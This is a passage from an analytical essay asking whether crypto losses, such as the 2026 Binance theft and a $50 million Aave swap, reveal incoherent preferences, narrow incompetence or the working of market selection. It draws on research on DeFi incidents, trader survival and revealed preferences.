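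The biggest theft of 2026 took place at the crypto exchange Binance in October. Binance lost about $6.3 billion through unauthorized withdrawals, and its early findings pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, according to ABC News' *Binance estimates security breach impact at $6.3 billion* (2026). Binance and its partners froze about $3 billion of the stolen assets, and the company promised to cover all losses. No private key leaked, as Chowdhary (2026) points out in *Binance breach*. The attackers had spent months getting to the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, using a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's own internal AI tools, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

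Faulty code can let attackers in without any key. In 44 of the 181 incidents that Zhou and colleagues studied, a contract lacked necessary logic or a necessary check. In 12, the attacker could call a contract again before it finished updating its records, and so might withdraw the same money more than once. Some bugs allow an attacker to repeat a profitable round trip until the contract is empty. The attacker is exploiting a mistake in the program, and correcting it ends the losses, although the repeated trades look a little like a money pump.

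A defender of the coherence view might look for incoherence in how a company spent its security budget before the theft. An exchange wastes money if it pays for expensive code audits but refuses cheap laptop protection that would prevent larger losses, much like the hospital administrator who misspends his budget in Yudkowsky's example. That would be a dominated strategy, and spending the budget better might have prevented the theft.

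Incoherent preferences could explain some companies' losses, but a theft is poor evidence for that explanation. A company with coherent preferences would spend its budget the same way as an incoherent one if it underestimated the risk from laptops. A company with an equally inconsistent budget could have avoided a theft because it happened to protect its laptops and neglected something that no attacker tried. To show that incoherence was responsible, we would need to know what the company believed about each risk when it decided what to pay for.

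### The $50 million swap

One loss is harder to explain as narrow incompetence, because the trader saw a terrible price and accepted it. On March 12, 2026, someone used Aave's website to exchange $50.4 million in dollar-linked tokens for about $36,000 worth of AAVE, Aave's own token. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) compares the accounts of Aave and CoW Swap, the trading service that handled the order. Aave says its website displayed the warning "High price impact (99.9%)" with a box to tick accepting that the trader might lose everything. According to its records, the trader ticked the box on a mobile device.

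Price impact is the amount by which an order worsens its own price. *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*, by yyctrader, reports that Aave distinguishes it from slippage. The distinction matters because a slippage tolerance protects a trader only from getting less than the quote, not from a ruinous quote.

The AMM formula explains most of the result. The last step of the trade went through a pool worth only about $73,000. Such pools normally hold equal values of their two tokens, so this one would have held about $36,500 worth of AAVE. Even a trader who puts in tens of millions of dollars will get slightly less AAVE than that.

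CoW Swap's software also made a bad trade worse. The service asks competing programs, called solvers, to find the best way to fill an order. The best early quotes would have returned $5 million to $6 million worth of AAVE, but an outdated limit on computation blocked them, leaving only a quote for about 329 AAVE tokens. Another solver later found a better route and won two auctions, but never submitted either trade. CoW Swap also found signs that the order had leaked from a private channel. According to reports based on blockchain data, the company that assembled the batch made about $34 million from the transaction, and a separate bot made about $9.9 million with a sandwich attack.

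Suppose the trader wanted AAVE at something like the market price and didn't understand the warning. Someone with coherent preferences and the same misunderstanding would also have ticked the box, while someone with cyclic preferences who understood the warning would almost certainly have refused. A person willing to pay a small fee for each swap in a cycle of tokens needn't be willing to give up 99.9% of their money on a single swap.

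We don't know that the trader misunderstood the warning. By March 15, they had contacted neither company, and they may have understood the warning and had some reason to accept the loss. Preferring $36,000 worth of AAVE to $50.4 million would be very strange, but a single strange preference doesn't make a cycle. A misunderstanding seems much more likely, particularly on a small screen, but a record of the trade doesn't show the trader's state of mind.

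Both companies responded by changing their software. CoW Swap corrected the computation limit, but this would have helped only a little, since even the rejected quotes would have cost the trader about 90% of the money. Aave announced a feature that blocks any swap with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns it off in the settings. This should prevent most accidents of this kind, and it would work equally well for customers whether their preferences are coherent or cyclic.

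### How much people lose, and to what

Zhou and colleagues found losses of at least $3.24 billion from attacks and accidents in DeFi between April 30, 2018 and April 30, 2022. They collected 181 incidents on the Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain blockchains from three public databases and labeled the causes by hand, with at least two researchers reviewing each incident. Weaknesses in contract code played a part in 42% of incidents, flaws in the design of a financial service in 40%, and outside services and operations, including keys, in 30%. An incident can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. Among the narrower categories, manipulation of prices on the blockchain accounted for 15% of incidents and compromised keys or wallets for 12%.

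For *Mapping the DeFi Crime Landscape* (2023), the criminologists Carpentier-Desjardins, Paquet-Clouston and colleagues collected a larger set of 1,141 crimes from 2017 to 2022. They started with 3,712 entries in three databases and removed duplicates, failed attacks, cases without sources and about 1,900 warnings about projects that hadn't yet taken anyone's money. They read every case, described how the criminals got the money, and grouped similar descriptions together, rather than starting with a list of causes. When they checked the reported losses for 50 random cases against other news reports, 47 matched.

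They put the total at about $30 billion, of which roughly two thirds came from only 105 crimes involving centralized businesses such as ordinary crypto exchanges. For DeFi, they could assign a loss and a type of service to 838 crimes, leaving out those in which criminals impersonated a legitimate project:

| How criminals got the money | Crimes | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited a technical weakness | 383 | $6.4 billion |
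| Exploited people, including theft by insiders | 28 | $980 million |
| Attacked a project by an unknown method | 22 | $321 million |
| Misused a contract they had created | 356 | $644 million |
| Misled investors and took their money | 49 | $906 million |

In the first three rows, which account for 83% of the money, outsiders or insiders stole from a legitimate project. The last two rows are more relevant to coherence arguments, because many of these victims chose to buy a token or invest in a project. They did so because they believed it was genuine, and an investor who maximized expected utility on the same false beliefs could have made the same purchase. A good background check would have prevented the loss whether or not the investor's preferences contained a cycle.

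The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted $3.41 billion stolen from January through early December 2025, slightly more than the $3.38 billion stolen the year before, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). Asia Times reports that the exchange Bybit lost $1.5 billion in February. Three thefts made up more than two thirds of the year's total, according to Fortune (2025), even though Chainalysis also counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets.

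It is less clear how much of the 2025 total came from stolen private keys. CryptoPotato's *North Korea Stole Over $2B in Crypto in 2025* reports that centralized services accounted for 88% of the value stolen in the first quarter, and describes the security of private keys as a fundamental problem for them. But this figure sorts thefts by victim rather than by cause, and covers only the quarter that included the Bybit theft, so it doesn't show what share of the whole year's losses was due to stolen keys.

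Loss totals for 2026 depend heavily on the cutoff date. In the first half of the year, the analysis company TRM Labs recorded 207 attacks, more than in any earlier six-month period, but losses of only about $972 million, less than half the $2.3 billion stolen in the first half of 2025. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) put the year's losses at $8.74 billion by the start of November. If that figure includes the Binance theft, as its size suggests, that one intrusion accounts for about 72% of it.

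Different trackers also count different things. Francis gives $2.51 billion for 2025, about $900 million less than Chainalysis. Carpentier-Desjardins and colleagues add that databases miss small or unreported crimes, and that investigators may discover only later that a thief had tricked an employee. Correcting such errors could change the ranking of causes, but it is unlikely to show that a recorded theft was a money pump.

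### Losses that nobody reports

A more serious problem with using these figures to compare the two views is that they come from people looking for theft, to whom a slow money pump would look like ordinary trading. Zhou and colleagues define an incident as an event that causes an unexpected financial loss, but a trader who pays a fee for each swap expects to pay it. Carpentier-Desjardins and colleagues include only illegal transfers of wealth from a victim to an offender, and charging someone for a swap they want is legal. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) has chapters on subjects such as market manipulation, scams and stolen funds, none of which would obviously cover a trader who kept buying back tokens she had traded away.

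We can therefore learn almost nothing from the absence of cyclic preferences in these records about how common they are or how much they cost. The losses they cause would be missing even if thousands of people were trading in circles. This doesn't change the explanation of the recorded losses, but it does weaken the claim that crypto losses are nearly always due to narrow incompetence. The records support that claim only for large reported losses, not for everything that traders lose.

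We also shouldn't attribute the missing losses to incoherence. Zhou and colleagues include losses from the ordering of transactions only if one of their three databases listed them. Their data contain two cases of front-running, in which an attacker gets ahead of someone else's transaction, and no sandwich attacks. The buyer who lost 0.24 ETH and the dealer who lost $19 to a faster trader would be missing from the data, just like the trader with cyclic preferences. The $50 million swap might be missing too, because it might not count as a theft.

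A trader who starts with $10,000 and goes round the three-token cycle a hundred times loses about $5,900 in fees. By a rough calculation, more than 570,000 traders would have to do this in a year for a hidden money pump to take as much as thieves stole in 2025. That is over three times the number of personal wallet thefts that Chainalysis counted. Fewer traders would be enough if they were richer or an exploiter charged them more than the pool's fee. These traders would not appear in a database of thefts, but their swaps on decentralized exchanges would be recorded on a public blockchain, where anyone can look for accounts that keep paying to return to the same token.

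## The view that markets select for accurate beliefs, patience and growing wealth

Most trading losses come from small mistakes, such as paying slightly too much for a token, rather than from theft or money pumps. The seller gains what the buyer loses, and over thousands of trades wealth gradually moves from some kinds of trader to others. On the third view, it moves toward traders who predict well, spend little and choose bets that make their wealth grow, whatever else they want.

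### Selection and learning

The idea began with an argument about companies. Economists assumed that firms maximize profits, and critics replied that managers lack the information to do so. Armen Alchian answered in 1950 that profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever their reasoning. In 1953, Milton Friedman compared the process to natural selection, arguing that businesses that happen to act like profit maximizers gain the resources to expand, while others tend to lose them. Alchian's claim was weaker than Friedman's. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his comparison with a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing.

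Paul Cootner made the same argument about investors in 1964. If some group forecast prices better than average, its members would grow richer, their forecasts would carry more weight in the market, and prices would move closer to the truth. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis.

Selection differs from learning, in which a trader changes how she trades after losing money. Under selection, money moves between traders, who may all trade as they did before, so a market could fill with coherent traders without anyone becoming more coherent.

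### A market on a coin toss

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, show how selection works in a simple market where two traders bet repeatedly on a fair coin. Trader A correctly believes the probability of heads is 50%, while Trader B believes it is 60%. Both have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their wealth is worth the same to them however rich they already are. Each trader therefore divides their money between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe in.

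Traders A and B each start with $100 and bet all of it. A puts $50 on heads and $50 on tails, and B puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails. The bets on the winning side share the $200 in proportion to their size. Since $110 of the $200 is on heads, a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 55 cents, the average of the two traders' beliefs.

If the coin lands heads, A has $90.91 and B has $109.09. If it then lands tails, A has $102.04 and B has $97.96. One head and one tail leave B 4% poorer than A, and she falls behind by the same proportion with every such pair. In the long run, A owns almost everything and the price of a heads ticket is close to 50 cents.

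The traders' shares of the wealth change just as probabilities do under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. An observer who starts out thinking the coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 60% of the time should, after seeing one head, put the chance that it is biased at 54.5%. B's share of the wealth after one head is also 54.5%. The price approaches the true probability as if someone were learning about the coin, although neither trader has changed their mind.

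This process can't make prices more accurate than the best forecaster in the market. If B's only rival put the probability of heads at 70%, B would take all the money and the price would settle at 60 cents.

### The survival index

Real traders also spend money. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, which measures how much a person values something next period compared with having it now. A trader with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95 spends 5% of her wealth each period and bets the rest, so her wealth changes like this:

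new wealth = old wealth × discount factor × (believed probability of the result ÷ price of the result)

Both traders face the same price, so it cancels out when we compare them. After each toss, the ratio of B's wealth to A's changes by the ratio of their discount factors times the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result. Over many tosses, heads and tails each come up about as often as their true probabilities imply. If we take logarithms and average, the trader whose wealth grows faster is the one with the higher survival index:

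survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy

The relative entropy measures how far a trader's beliefs are from the truth. If the true probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the trader believes q₁, q₂ and so on, it is:

p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

It is zero when her beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise. Now suppose that A has a discount factor of 0.95 and B has one of 0.98:

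| Trader | Believed chance of heads | Discount factor | Log of discount factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.041 |

B ends up with almost all the wealth, although she is wrong about the coin. For every pair of one head and one tail, she falls 4% behind A in the betting but gains 6.4% on him by spending less. The price of a heads ticket eventually settles at 60 cents. If B had believed that heads had a probability of 63%, her patience would not have made up for her error, and A would have won.

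Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a much more general result. If markets are complete, meaning people can trade on every possible event, and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, then discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. A cautious trader and a bold one have the same prospects if they are equally patient and accurate. Any trader whose combined index of patience and accuracy is below the highest in the market eventually has almost nothing.

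This is because traders with different beliefs sell each other their claims on outcomes they consider impossible. B is certain that the coin will come up heads about 60% of the time in the long run, so she sells whatever she would own if it came up heads half the time, in return for more in the outcomes she expects. But the coin is fair and does come up heads half the time in the long run, so if the two traders are equally patient, B ends up with nothing.

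Traders can learn the truth and still be driven out of the market if they learn it too slowly. Among equally patient traders who all use Bayes' rule, those with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly, and the delay costs them enough wealth that they eventually lose out to those with fewer.

### Coherent losers

Both A and B maximize expected utility. A loses his place in the market even though his preferences are coherent and his beliefs are correct. He hasn't made a mistake, because he is spending his money sooner, as he prefers. In *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, Blume and Easley (2010) define the market selection hypothesis as a claim about which traders win "among expected utility maximizers". Because all the traders in their theorem have coherent preferences, the theorem cannot show that markets select for coherence.

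B may not be mistaken about the coin. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003) show in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that a trader with a wrong belief behaves exactly like one with correct beliefs who cares more about wealth in some outcomes than in others. Someone who knew the coin was fair, but valued wealth one and a half times as much after heads as after tails, would place the same bets as B and so have the same gains and losses.

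The arithmetic extends informally to an incoherent trader. Suppose Trader C knows that the coin is fair, has a discount factor of 0.98 and bets like the others, but has cyclic preferences over three tokens and trades around the full cycle once per toss. The swap fees take about 0.9% of her wealth each time, which lowers her index from −0.020 to −0.029. Her index is still higher than those of A and B, who are both expected-utility maximizers, so she outlasts them.

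If C went round the cycle three times per toss, her index would fall to −0.047 and she would lose to B. A preference cycle reduces her wealth, as impatience or a wrong belief does, and the size of the loss depends on how often she goes round it. An exploiter who led her round fifty times per toss would quickly ruin her, but the theory of market selection does not imply that such an exploiter will appear.

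Blume and Easley's 2008 survey describes work by Scott Condie on another departure from expected utility, in which traders consider a whole set of probabilities and judge each investment by whichever is worst for it. In an economy whose total resources never vary, these traders can survive alongside expected-utility maximizers with correct beliefs by avoiding risk altogether. If total resources vary, and the true probabilities lie well inside the set they consider, they vanish. Either they avoid the risk and others earn the reward for bearing it, or they take some of it and behave like traders with wrong beliefs.

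Easley and Yang, in *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, study investors who feel losses on their stocks more strongly than gains. With realistic numbers, such investors eventually lose out to otherwise identical investors, mostly because they hold too little stock. But after 100 years they still have, on average, more than half the share of wealth they started with. A two percent difference in patience can also be enough for them to take over instead.

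These results give some support to the idea that markets weed out certain incoherent preferences. However, the loss-averse investors fall behind because they invest too cautiously, even if nobody exploits them through a cycle of trades. The investors who beat them aren't standard expected-utility maximizers either, so the results don't show that the market rewards coherence.

### Betting to grow

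Traders with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs follow the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. Under this rule, a gambler chooses the bets that maximize the expected logarithm of her wealth, and therefore its long-run growth rate.

*Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* (Blume, 2011) gives the example of a gambler who can make 50 bets in a row, each with a two-thirds chance of winning as much as she stakes and a one-third chance of losing the stake. To maximize her expected wealth, she should bet everything each time. Her expected wealth at the end is then about 1.8 million times what she started with. That average comes entirely from a chance of about one in 640 million that she wins every bet, and if she loses even one, she ends with nothing.

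Suppose instead that she stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time. Her wealth then grows at an average rate per bet of:

(2/3) log(1 + f) + (1/3) log(1 − f)

Her wealth typically grows fastest when f, the fraction she stakes on each bet, is one third. In a typical run of 50 bets, she ends up with about 17 times her starting wealth. If she staked two thirds instead, she would typically end up with only 28% of it, even though the odds favored her on every bet.

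The gambler who bets everything has coherent preferences, since she maximizes her expected wealth. Her beliefs are also correct, but she will almost certainly go broke. A crypto trader who borrows heavily to make a good bet could lose everything for the same reason.

Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that even in a market, where the odds depend on other traders' bets, a trader eventually owns everything if her rule for saving and investing gives her share of the wealth the fastest expected growth. She can achieve this by saving at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else and dividing her savings among the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. A patient, accurate trader with logarithmic utility would do this, but so could a simple program with no preferences. Expected-utility maximizers who save just as much but invest differently can lose everything to traders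 whose rules no expected-utility maximizer would follow.

Attitudes to risk affect survival in the 1992 result but not in the later theorem, where traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy. The 1992 result takes each trader's saving rate as given, so a trader who invests too boldly or too cautiously can't make up for it by saving more.

Firms can face a similar conflict between maximizing and surviving. Blume and Easley report a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that maximize the expected value of the dividends they pay, with later dividends counting for less. Such a firm limits how much of its earnings it keeps in reserve, so a long enough run of bad luck will bankrupt it. If new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, almost all the long-term survivors will be firms that didn't maximize profits.

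### When being right isn't enough

Selection can also favor wrong beliefs if traders can't bet on everything they disagree about. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two equally patient traders buy the same asset every period. One correctly expects it to double her money, while the other always expects it to triple his. His optimism makes him save more, so he buys more of a profitable asset. The realistic trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half in the first period to 2.5% in the tenth. She can't profit from his mistake because nobody offers a bet against the return he expects. If she could make that bet, his share would shrink toward zero instead.

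Even where selection works, it can take a very long time. In the coin market, B's advantage over A is only about 1% per toss, so luck can easily hide it. If they start with equal wealth, B has roughly a 70% chance of being richer after 100 tosses and a 95% chance after 1,000.

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, finds that selection is "excessively slow" even in a model with realistic numbers where investors have the same preferences. If their preferences differ slightly, an investor whose beliefs are badly and permanently wrong can take over the market. QuantEcon's online lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* simulates a slightly optimistic trader competing with an accurate one. After 200 periods, the accurate trader was ahead in 39 of 50 runs. She was ahead in all 50 only by the 2,000th period.

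Traders can still affect prices after losing most of their wealth. Kogan and colleagues note that people with wrong beliefs may bet heavily on very unlikely events. Those bets can change the prices of the events, and so the price of any asset whose value depends on them, even if the bettors own almost nothing. So we can't infer from a strange price that foolish traders still control much of the money.

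### How an optimist survives

Preferences pose a more basic problem for the market selection hypothesis. Standard models use a single number to describe both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to postpone spending to have more later. In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) lets these two attitudes vary separately and finds that, for a broad range of plausible values, traders with less accurate beliefs survive alongside more accurate ones or even take over.

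Suppose a trader overestimates the economy's growth and has lost nearly all her money. Three effects determine whether she can recover. She invests more in risky assets than an accurate trader does, and these pay a higher return on average. Her larger bets also make her wealth more volatile, which slows its long-run growth. Her high expectations may also lead her to save more. In the standard model, these effects together always leave the less accurate trader at a disadvantage. When attitudes toward risk and toward shifting spending over time can vary separately, the combined effects can give her an advantage.

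Suppose the optimist overestimates growth by half a percentage point per period, both traders have a risk aversion of 5, and both are fairly willing to postpone spending. Under QuantEcon's formulas, the extra risk she takes adds 0.5 percentage points to the growth of her wealth relative to the accurate trader's, the sharper swings subtract about 0.2, and her extra saving adds about 0.55. Her wealth therefore grows roughly 0.8 percentage points faster per period, so she recovers. As she becomes richer, her optimism pushes up prices and reduces the reward for taking risk, which can stop her from eventually holding all the wealth.

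With the same optimism and the same willingness to postpone spending, the outcome depends on how much both traders dislike risk:

| Risk aversion | Long-run outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.39 | Either trader may take over, depending on luck |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | The accurate trader takes over |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both survive |
| Above 10.7 | The optimist takes over |

It's unclear whether the traders in this model are coherent. Borovička (2011) explains, in an earlier draft with the same title, that people with such preferences may care about when they learn the result of a gamble, even if the final payments are the same. We might still be able to describe them as maximizing expected utility if the timing of the news is part of what they value. Otherwise, they violate expected utility theory but can still survive.

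### Why careless traders might persist

Other models don't assume that traders plan their saving and spending over an endless future. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) describes a market with two kinds of trader. Disciplined traders process information well and follow careful rules, while careless traders rely on emotion, rules of thumb or recent trends. Whichever kind does better becomes more common.

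Each kind may benefit from the other. Disciplined traders profit from the bad prices that careless ones create, so they do best when they are rare. Careless traders benefit from disciplined ones, who make it easier to trade and keep prices closer to true values. If the two kinds would otherwise do equally well, the disciplined share of the market settles at:

(b − k) / (b + d)

Here b is how much disciplined traders gain when nearly everyone else is careless, d is how much careless traders gain when nearly everyone else is disciplined, and k is the extra cost of being disciplined. In Zhang's example, b is 1, d is 0.6 and k is 0.4, so 37.5% of traders end up disciplined, whatever the starting share.

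Disciplined and careless traders both survive only if the difference in their costs is moderate. If discipline costs more than careless traders' mistakes are worth, nobody stays disciplined. Cheaper trading by AI lowers k, the extra cost of discipline, but even removing that cost would raise the disciplined share only to 62.5%. Careless trading would disappear only if discipline became cheaper than carelessness by at least 0.6.

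The result also depends on the two kinds benefiting each other on balance. If they harm each other on balance, the market moves toward whichever kind is common enough at the start. Zhang suggests that this could happen if many automated traders use similar data and models and all react at once.

Zhang assumes these benefits and costs rather than measuring them, so the model shows only that careless trading could persist. The assumption that careless traders benefit from disciplined ones seems doubtful on a decentralized exchange, where fast traders may be running sandwich attacks. If d were −0.5 in the same example, the careless traders would vanish. The two groups might still benefit each other on balance, since other fast traders correct prices and people who deposit tokens in AMM pools make trading possible.

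Zhang's model also combines selection with learning. A kind of trading can become more common because the people who use it grow richer or because others copy them, and the equations don't distinguish between the two. A market can become more disciplined either way, but the traders themselves change only through copying.

### What happens in crypto markets

Crypto markets violate several assumptions of Blume and Easley's theorem, including the assumption that markets are complete. If nobody lends a token or offers a contract on its price, someone who expects it to collapse can only refuse to buy it. She keeps her own money but takes none from the optimists, who may go on setting the price as long as they have savings.

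The theorem also assumes that the same traders stay in the market forever. But anyone can join a crypto market with money earned elsewhere, so new losers can replace those who leave. Suppose newcomers bring in $10 million a month and, as a group, lose a fifth of their holdings each month. Selection acts on each of them, but the group's holdings will settle at about $50 million, where its monthly losses equal the money coming in.

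*An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025) models a population in which people regularly leave and others replace them. It finds that the kinds of belief that survive depend on uncertainty. People who tend toward extreme beliefs do better when there is little uncertainty, and people with milder beliefs do better when there is a lot. The market may therefore favor different newcomers at different times.

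Theft is a third problem, because in the theorem wealth changes hands only through trade. Suppose Trader D in the coin market knows that the coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.98, but has a 5% chance each period of losing half her wealth to a thief. Counting theft as a drain on her growth lowers her survival index from −0.020 to about −0.055, so B, who is wrong about the coin but loses nothing to theft, takes over the market. If the thief took everything, D's accuracy and patience wouldn't help her unless she could bring in more money from outside.

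Total crypto wealth can also grow or shrink very quickly. Blume and Easley show that when an economy's resources grow or shrink fast enough, attitudes to risk can again affect who survives. A trader who would lose in a stable market might then win because of how she values additional wealth.

This view therefore predicts that wealth will tend to move toward traders who forecast well, reinvest their gains, avoid bets large enough to ruin them and keep their money safe. It also predicts that gaps in the market and new arrivals will slow or reverse this process, so it doesn't imply that crypto markets will come to consist of accurate, patient traders. Coherent traders who bet too much or spend too fast should end up with a smaller share of the wealth. Traders with cyclic preferences should lose only what the cycle costs them, which may be less than a coherent rival loses through a bad forecast.

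We would have to follow individual accounts to distinguish selection from the view that losses make traders more coherent. If only selection is at work, different accounts should come to hold most of the money over time, but each trader should keep making the same kinds of trade until they run out of money or leave. If traders are learning from their losses, they should stop making the kinds of trade that lost them money.

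## Whether a trading loss can reveal an incoherent preference

Following accounts over time could show that traders stop making a certain kind of losing trade, but not why they made it. If a trader sells one ETH for $1,900 and buys one back an hour later for $2,000, she ends up with the same one ETH but $100 less, just as she would after a money pump.

### One loss, several explanations

At least four explanations fit this loss, and only the fourth involves incoherent preferences. The trader may have expected the price to fall and been wrong. She may have meant to sell a different token and reversed the trade when she noticed. She may have wanted to record a loss that would cut her tax bill by $300. Or she may prefer $1,900 to an ETH, an ETH to $2,000, and $2,000 to $1,900, which is a cycle.

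Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, show how easily a mistaken belief, even about a fair coin, can pass for an odd preference. After three heads in a row, a woman chooses between two bets on the next flip. One pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and the other pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. Each bet has an even chance of paying $120, but the first pays $5 more otherwise. She takes the second. After three tails, she likewise takes a worse bet that pays more on heads. When she hasn't seen any flips, she picks the better bet.

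A gambler who bets on tails after three heads may believe that tails is "due", an error known as the gambler's fallacy, or she may just enjoy winning money on tails after three heads. Her bets fit both explanations, and neither makes her preferences incoherent. Kőszegi and Rabin favor the first, partly because it helps to explain her other choices. Suppose that after three heads she prefers a bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. We can conclude that she likes oranges more than apples if she thinks tails is due, but we learn almost nothing about her taste in fruit if she just has peculiar tastes about coins.

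The two economists describe their method more fully in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008). They make a minimal assumption about what a person wants, such as that she prefers more money to less however the coin lands. They then use her bets to infer her beliefs and compare those beliefs with the true probabilities. This works well for a coin because we know the odds. Nobody knows the true probability that ETH will fall in the next hour, so a loss doesn't even show that the trader who sold at $1,900 made a mistake. She may have made a sensible forecast that turned out badly.

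Much also depends on the assumption that she wants money. Someone who loses on every trade could be trying to make money and doing it badly, or could be losing it on purpose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that favoring simple explanations won't settle such questions. We have to know something about the agent's aims already. That is easy enough for most human traders, but harder for an AI agent like Lobstar Wilde, which showed little interest in money.

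### Utility functions over whole histories

Bales's objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function applies to losing trades too. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gives a simple way to construct such a function, which depends on the agent's whole history. It assigns 1 to whatever action the agent takes in each situation and 0 to every other action, so whatever the agent does has the highest possible utility. Under this function, a trader who pays three fees to get back to token A maximizes her utility, because she values exactly that series of swaps.

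According to AI Impacts' reconstruction, Shah concludes that if every possible behavior maximizes some utility function, we can't infer that an AI system is dangerous from the fact that it maximizes one. The same premise would mean that no trader can have incoherent preferences. Crypto losses then couldn't be punishment for incoherence, and the view that they are would predict nothing.

Defenders of coherence arguments reply that they mean preferences over particular things, such as tokens and money, not utility functions over whole histories. If the trader cares only about which token she ends up with and how much money she has, no ranking of the three tokens can explain why she paid for a round trip. She may value the series of swaps itself, but that doesn't earn her any money. A training process that scores a trading program on its final balance will also penalize such round trips, however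 we describe the program's preferences.

*A simple toy coherence theorem* makes this reply precise. It considers an agent that moves from state to state, where each action has only one possible result and only the final state has any value. Suppose the agent can hold token A, B or C, can switch for free at each step, and always keeps what it has. Keeping A is optimal only if A is at least as valuable as B and C, and the same reasoning applies to keeping B or C, so the agent's rule is optimal only if all three tokens are equally valuable. If we know they aren't, we can fault the rule without any exploiter or money pump.

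But the proof compares what the agent would do from several starting points, and a record of one trader's swaps covers only one. If she started and ended with A, perhaps she likes A best. Preferences can be incoherent if they are limited to outcomes, but we still can't infer incoherence from a single trading history.

Some inconsistencies also cost a trader little. The theorem extends to agents that are only nearly optimal. If such an agent sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A, it must value the two nearly equally. A trader who keeps changing her mind between two tokens may hardly care which one she holds.

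The reply to Shah still works for most crypto traders, because what we know about people and about how developers train trading programs suggests that both trade to make money.

### Bad choices by coherent traders

Suppose a trading app offers two routes for exchanging $1,000. The default returns 0.25 ETH and the other returns 0.5 ETH. The trader accepts the default without looking. She has made a dominated choice, since she would rather have 0.5 ETH than 0.25 whatever happens to the price afterward. But her preferences are coherent, because she ranks the two results correctly and only failed to notice that she was choosing between them.

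According to coherence arguments, incoherent preferences lead to dominated choices, but it doesn't follow that every dominated choice comes from incoherent preferences.

A defender could still call her choice incoherent. *A simple toy coherence theorem* defines coherence in terms of revealed preferences, meaning the preferences that an agent's choices display, whatever else is going on inside it. The trader takes 0.5 ETH when the app shows her both amounts side by side, but 0.25 ETH when it hides the better route behind a default. Both results were available each time, so her choices conflict. A simple trading program may have no preferences beyond the ones its choices display. The loss is the same whether we call it incoherence or incompetence, and a developer who wants to prevent such losses may not care which term we use.

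The first view would then explain far more losses, including that of the person who swapped $50.4 million for $36,000 worth of AAVE, since they would presumably have refused to exchange the same sums in cash.

But almost any avoidable error would also count as incoherence. Someone who keeps a weak password, but would change it if she understood the risk, also chooses differently when the same options look different. The claim that losses punish incoherence would then mean little more than that losses punish choices people would have made differently if they had been paying attention, which is already the narrow-incompetence view.

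The fix is also different. If the app makes the better route the default, the trader stops losing money but keeps all her preferences, including any cyclic ones over three tokens. By the test of changing one thing at a time, her loss was therefore due to narrow incompetence.

I think using the word broadly is harmless for someone who only wants to predict that successful traders will waste little money. It becomes misleading if they also predict that those traders will acquire a single utility function covering everything they care about, because a trader can learn to check the default without learning anything about how she ranks her options.

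An experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, suggests a way to separate mistakes from preferences that people stand by. They gave subjects an incentive to report which axioms of choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The subjects then chose between lotteries, and those whose choices broke an axiom they had endorsed got a chance to reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the axiom, so the original choices were mistakes by their own standards.

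This gives the coherence view some support, because it shows that people sometimes move toward coherence. But these subjects changed their choices after seeing that two things they had said they wanted conflicted, without anyone taking their money first.

### A coherent pool that loses money

If coherent preferences protected an agent from losses, an automated market maker should be very well protected, because it follows one fixed, public rule. For example, a pool might hold 100 ETH and 10,000 USDC and charge no fee. The product of its reserves must stay at 1,000,000, and the going price is $100 per ETH.

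Huang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies*, point out that we can view a pool's trading rule as a utility function that represents its preferences over what it holds. For a pool with x ETH and y USDC, the function can be:

u(x, y) = log x + log y

Every trade the pool accepts leaves u unchanged, a rule that *Liquidity provision of utility indifference type in decentralized exchanges* (2025) describes as a "utility indifference principle". The pool has no desires, but coherence requires only that some utility function represent an agent's preferences, and u represents the pool's exactly. The conditions about probabilities don't apply because the pool never chooses between gambles.

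No cycle of trades can drain this pool. Anyone who takes ETH out and later puts it all back leaves the pool with 100 ETH, and the rule then requires it to hold 10,000 USDC (1,000,000 / 100). The number, size and order of the trades make no difference.

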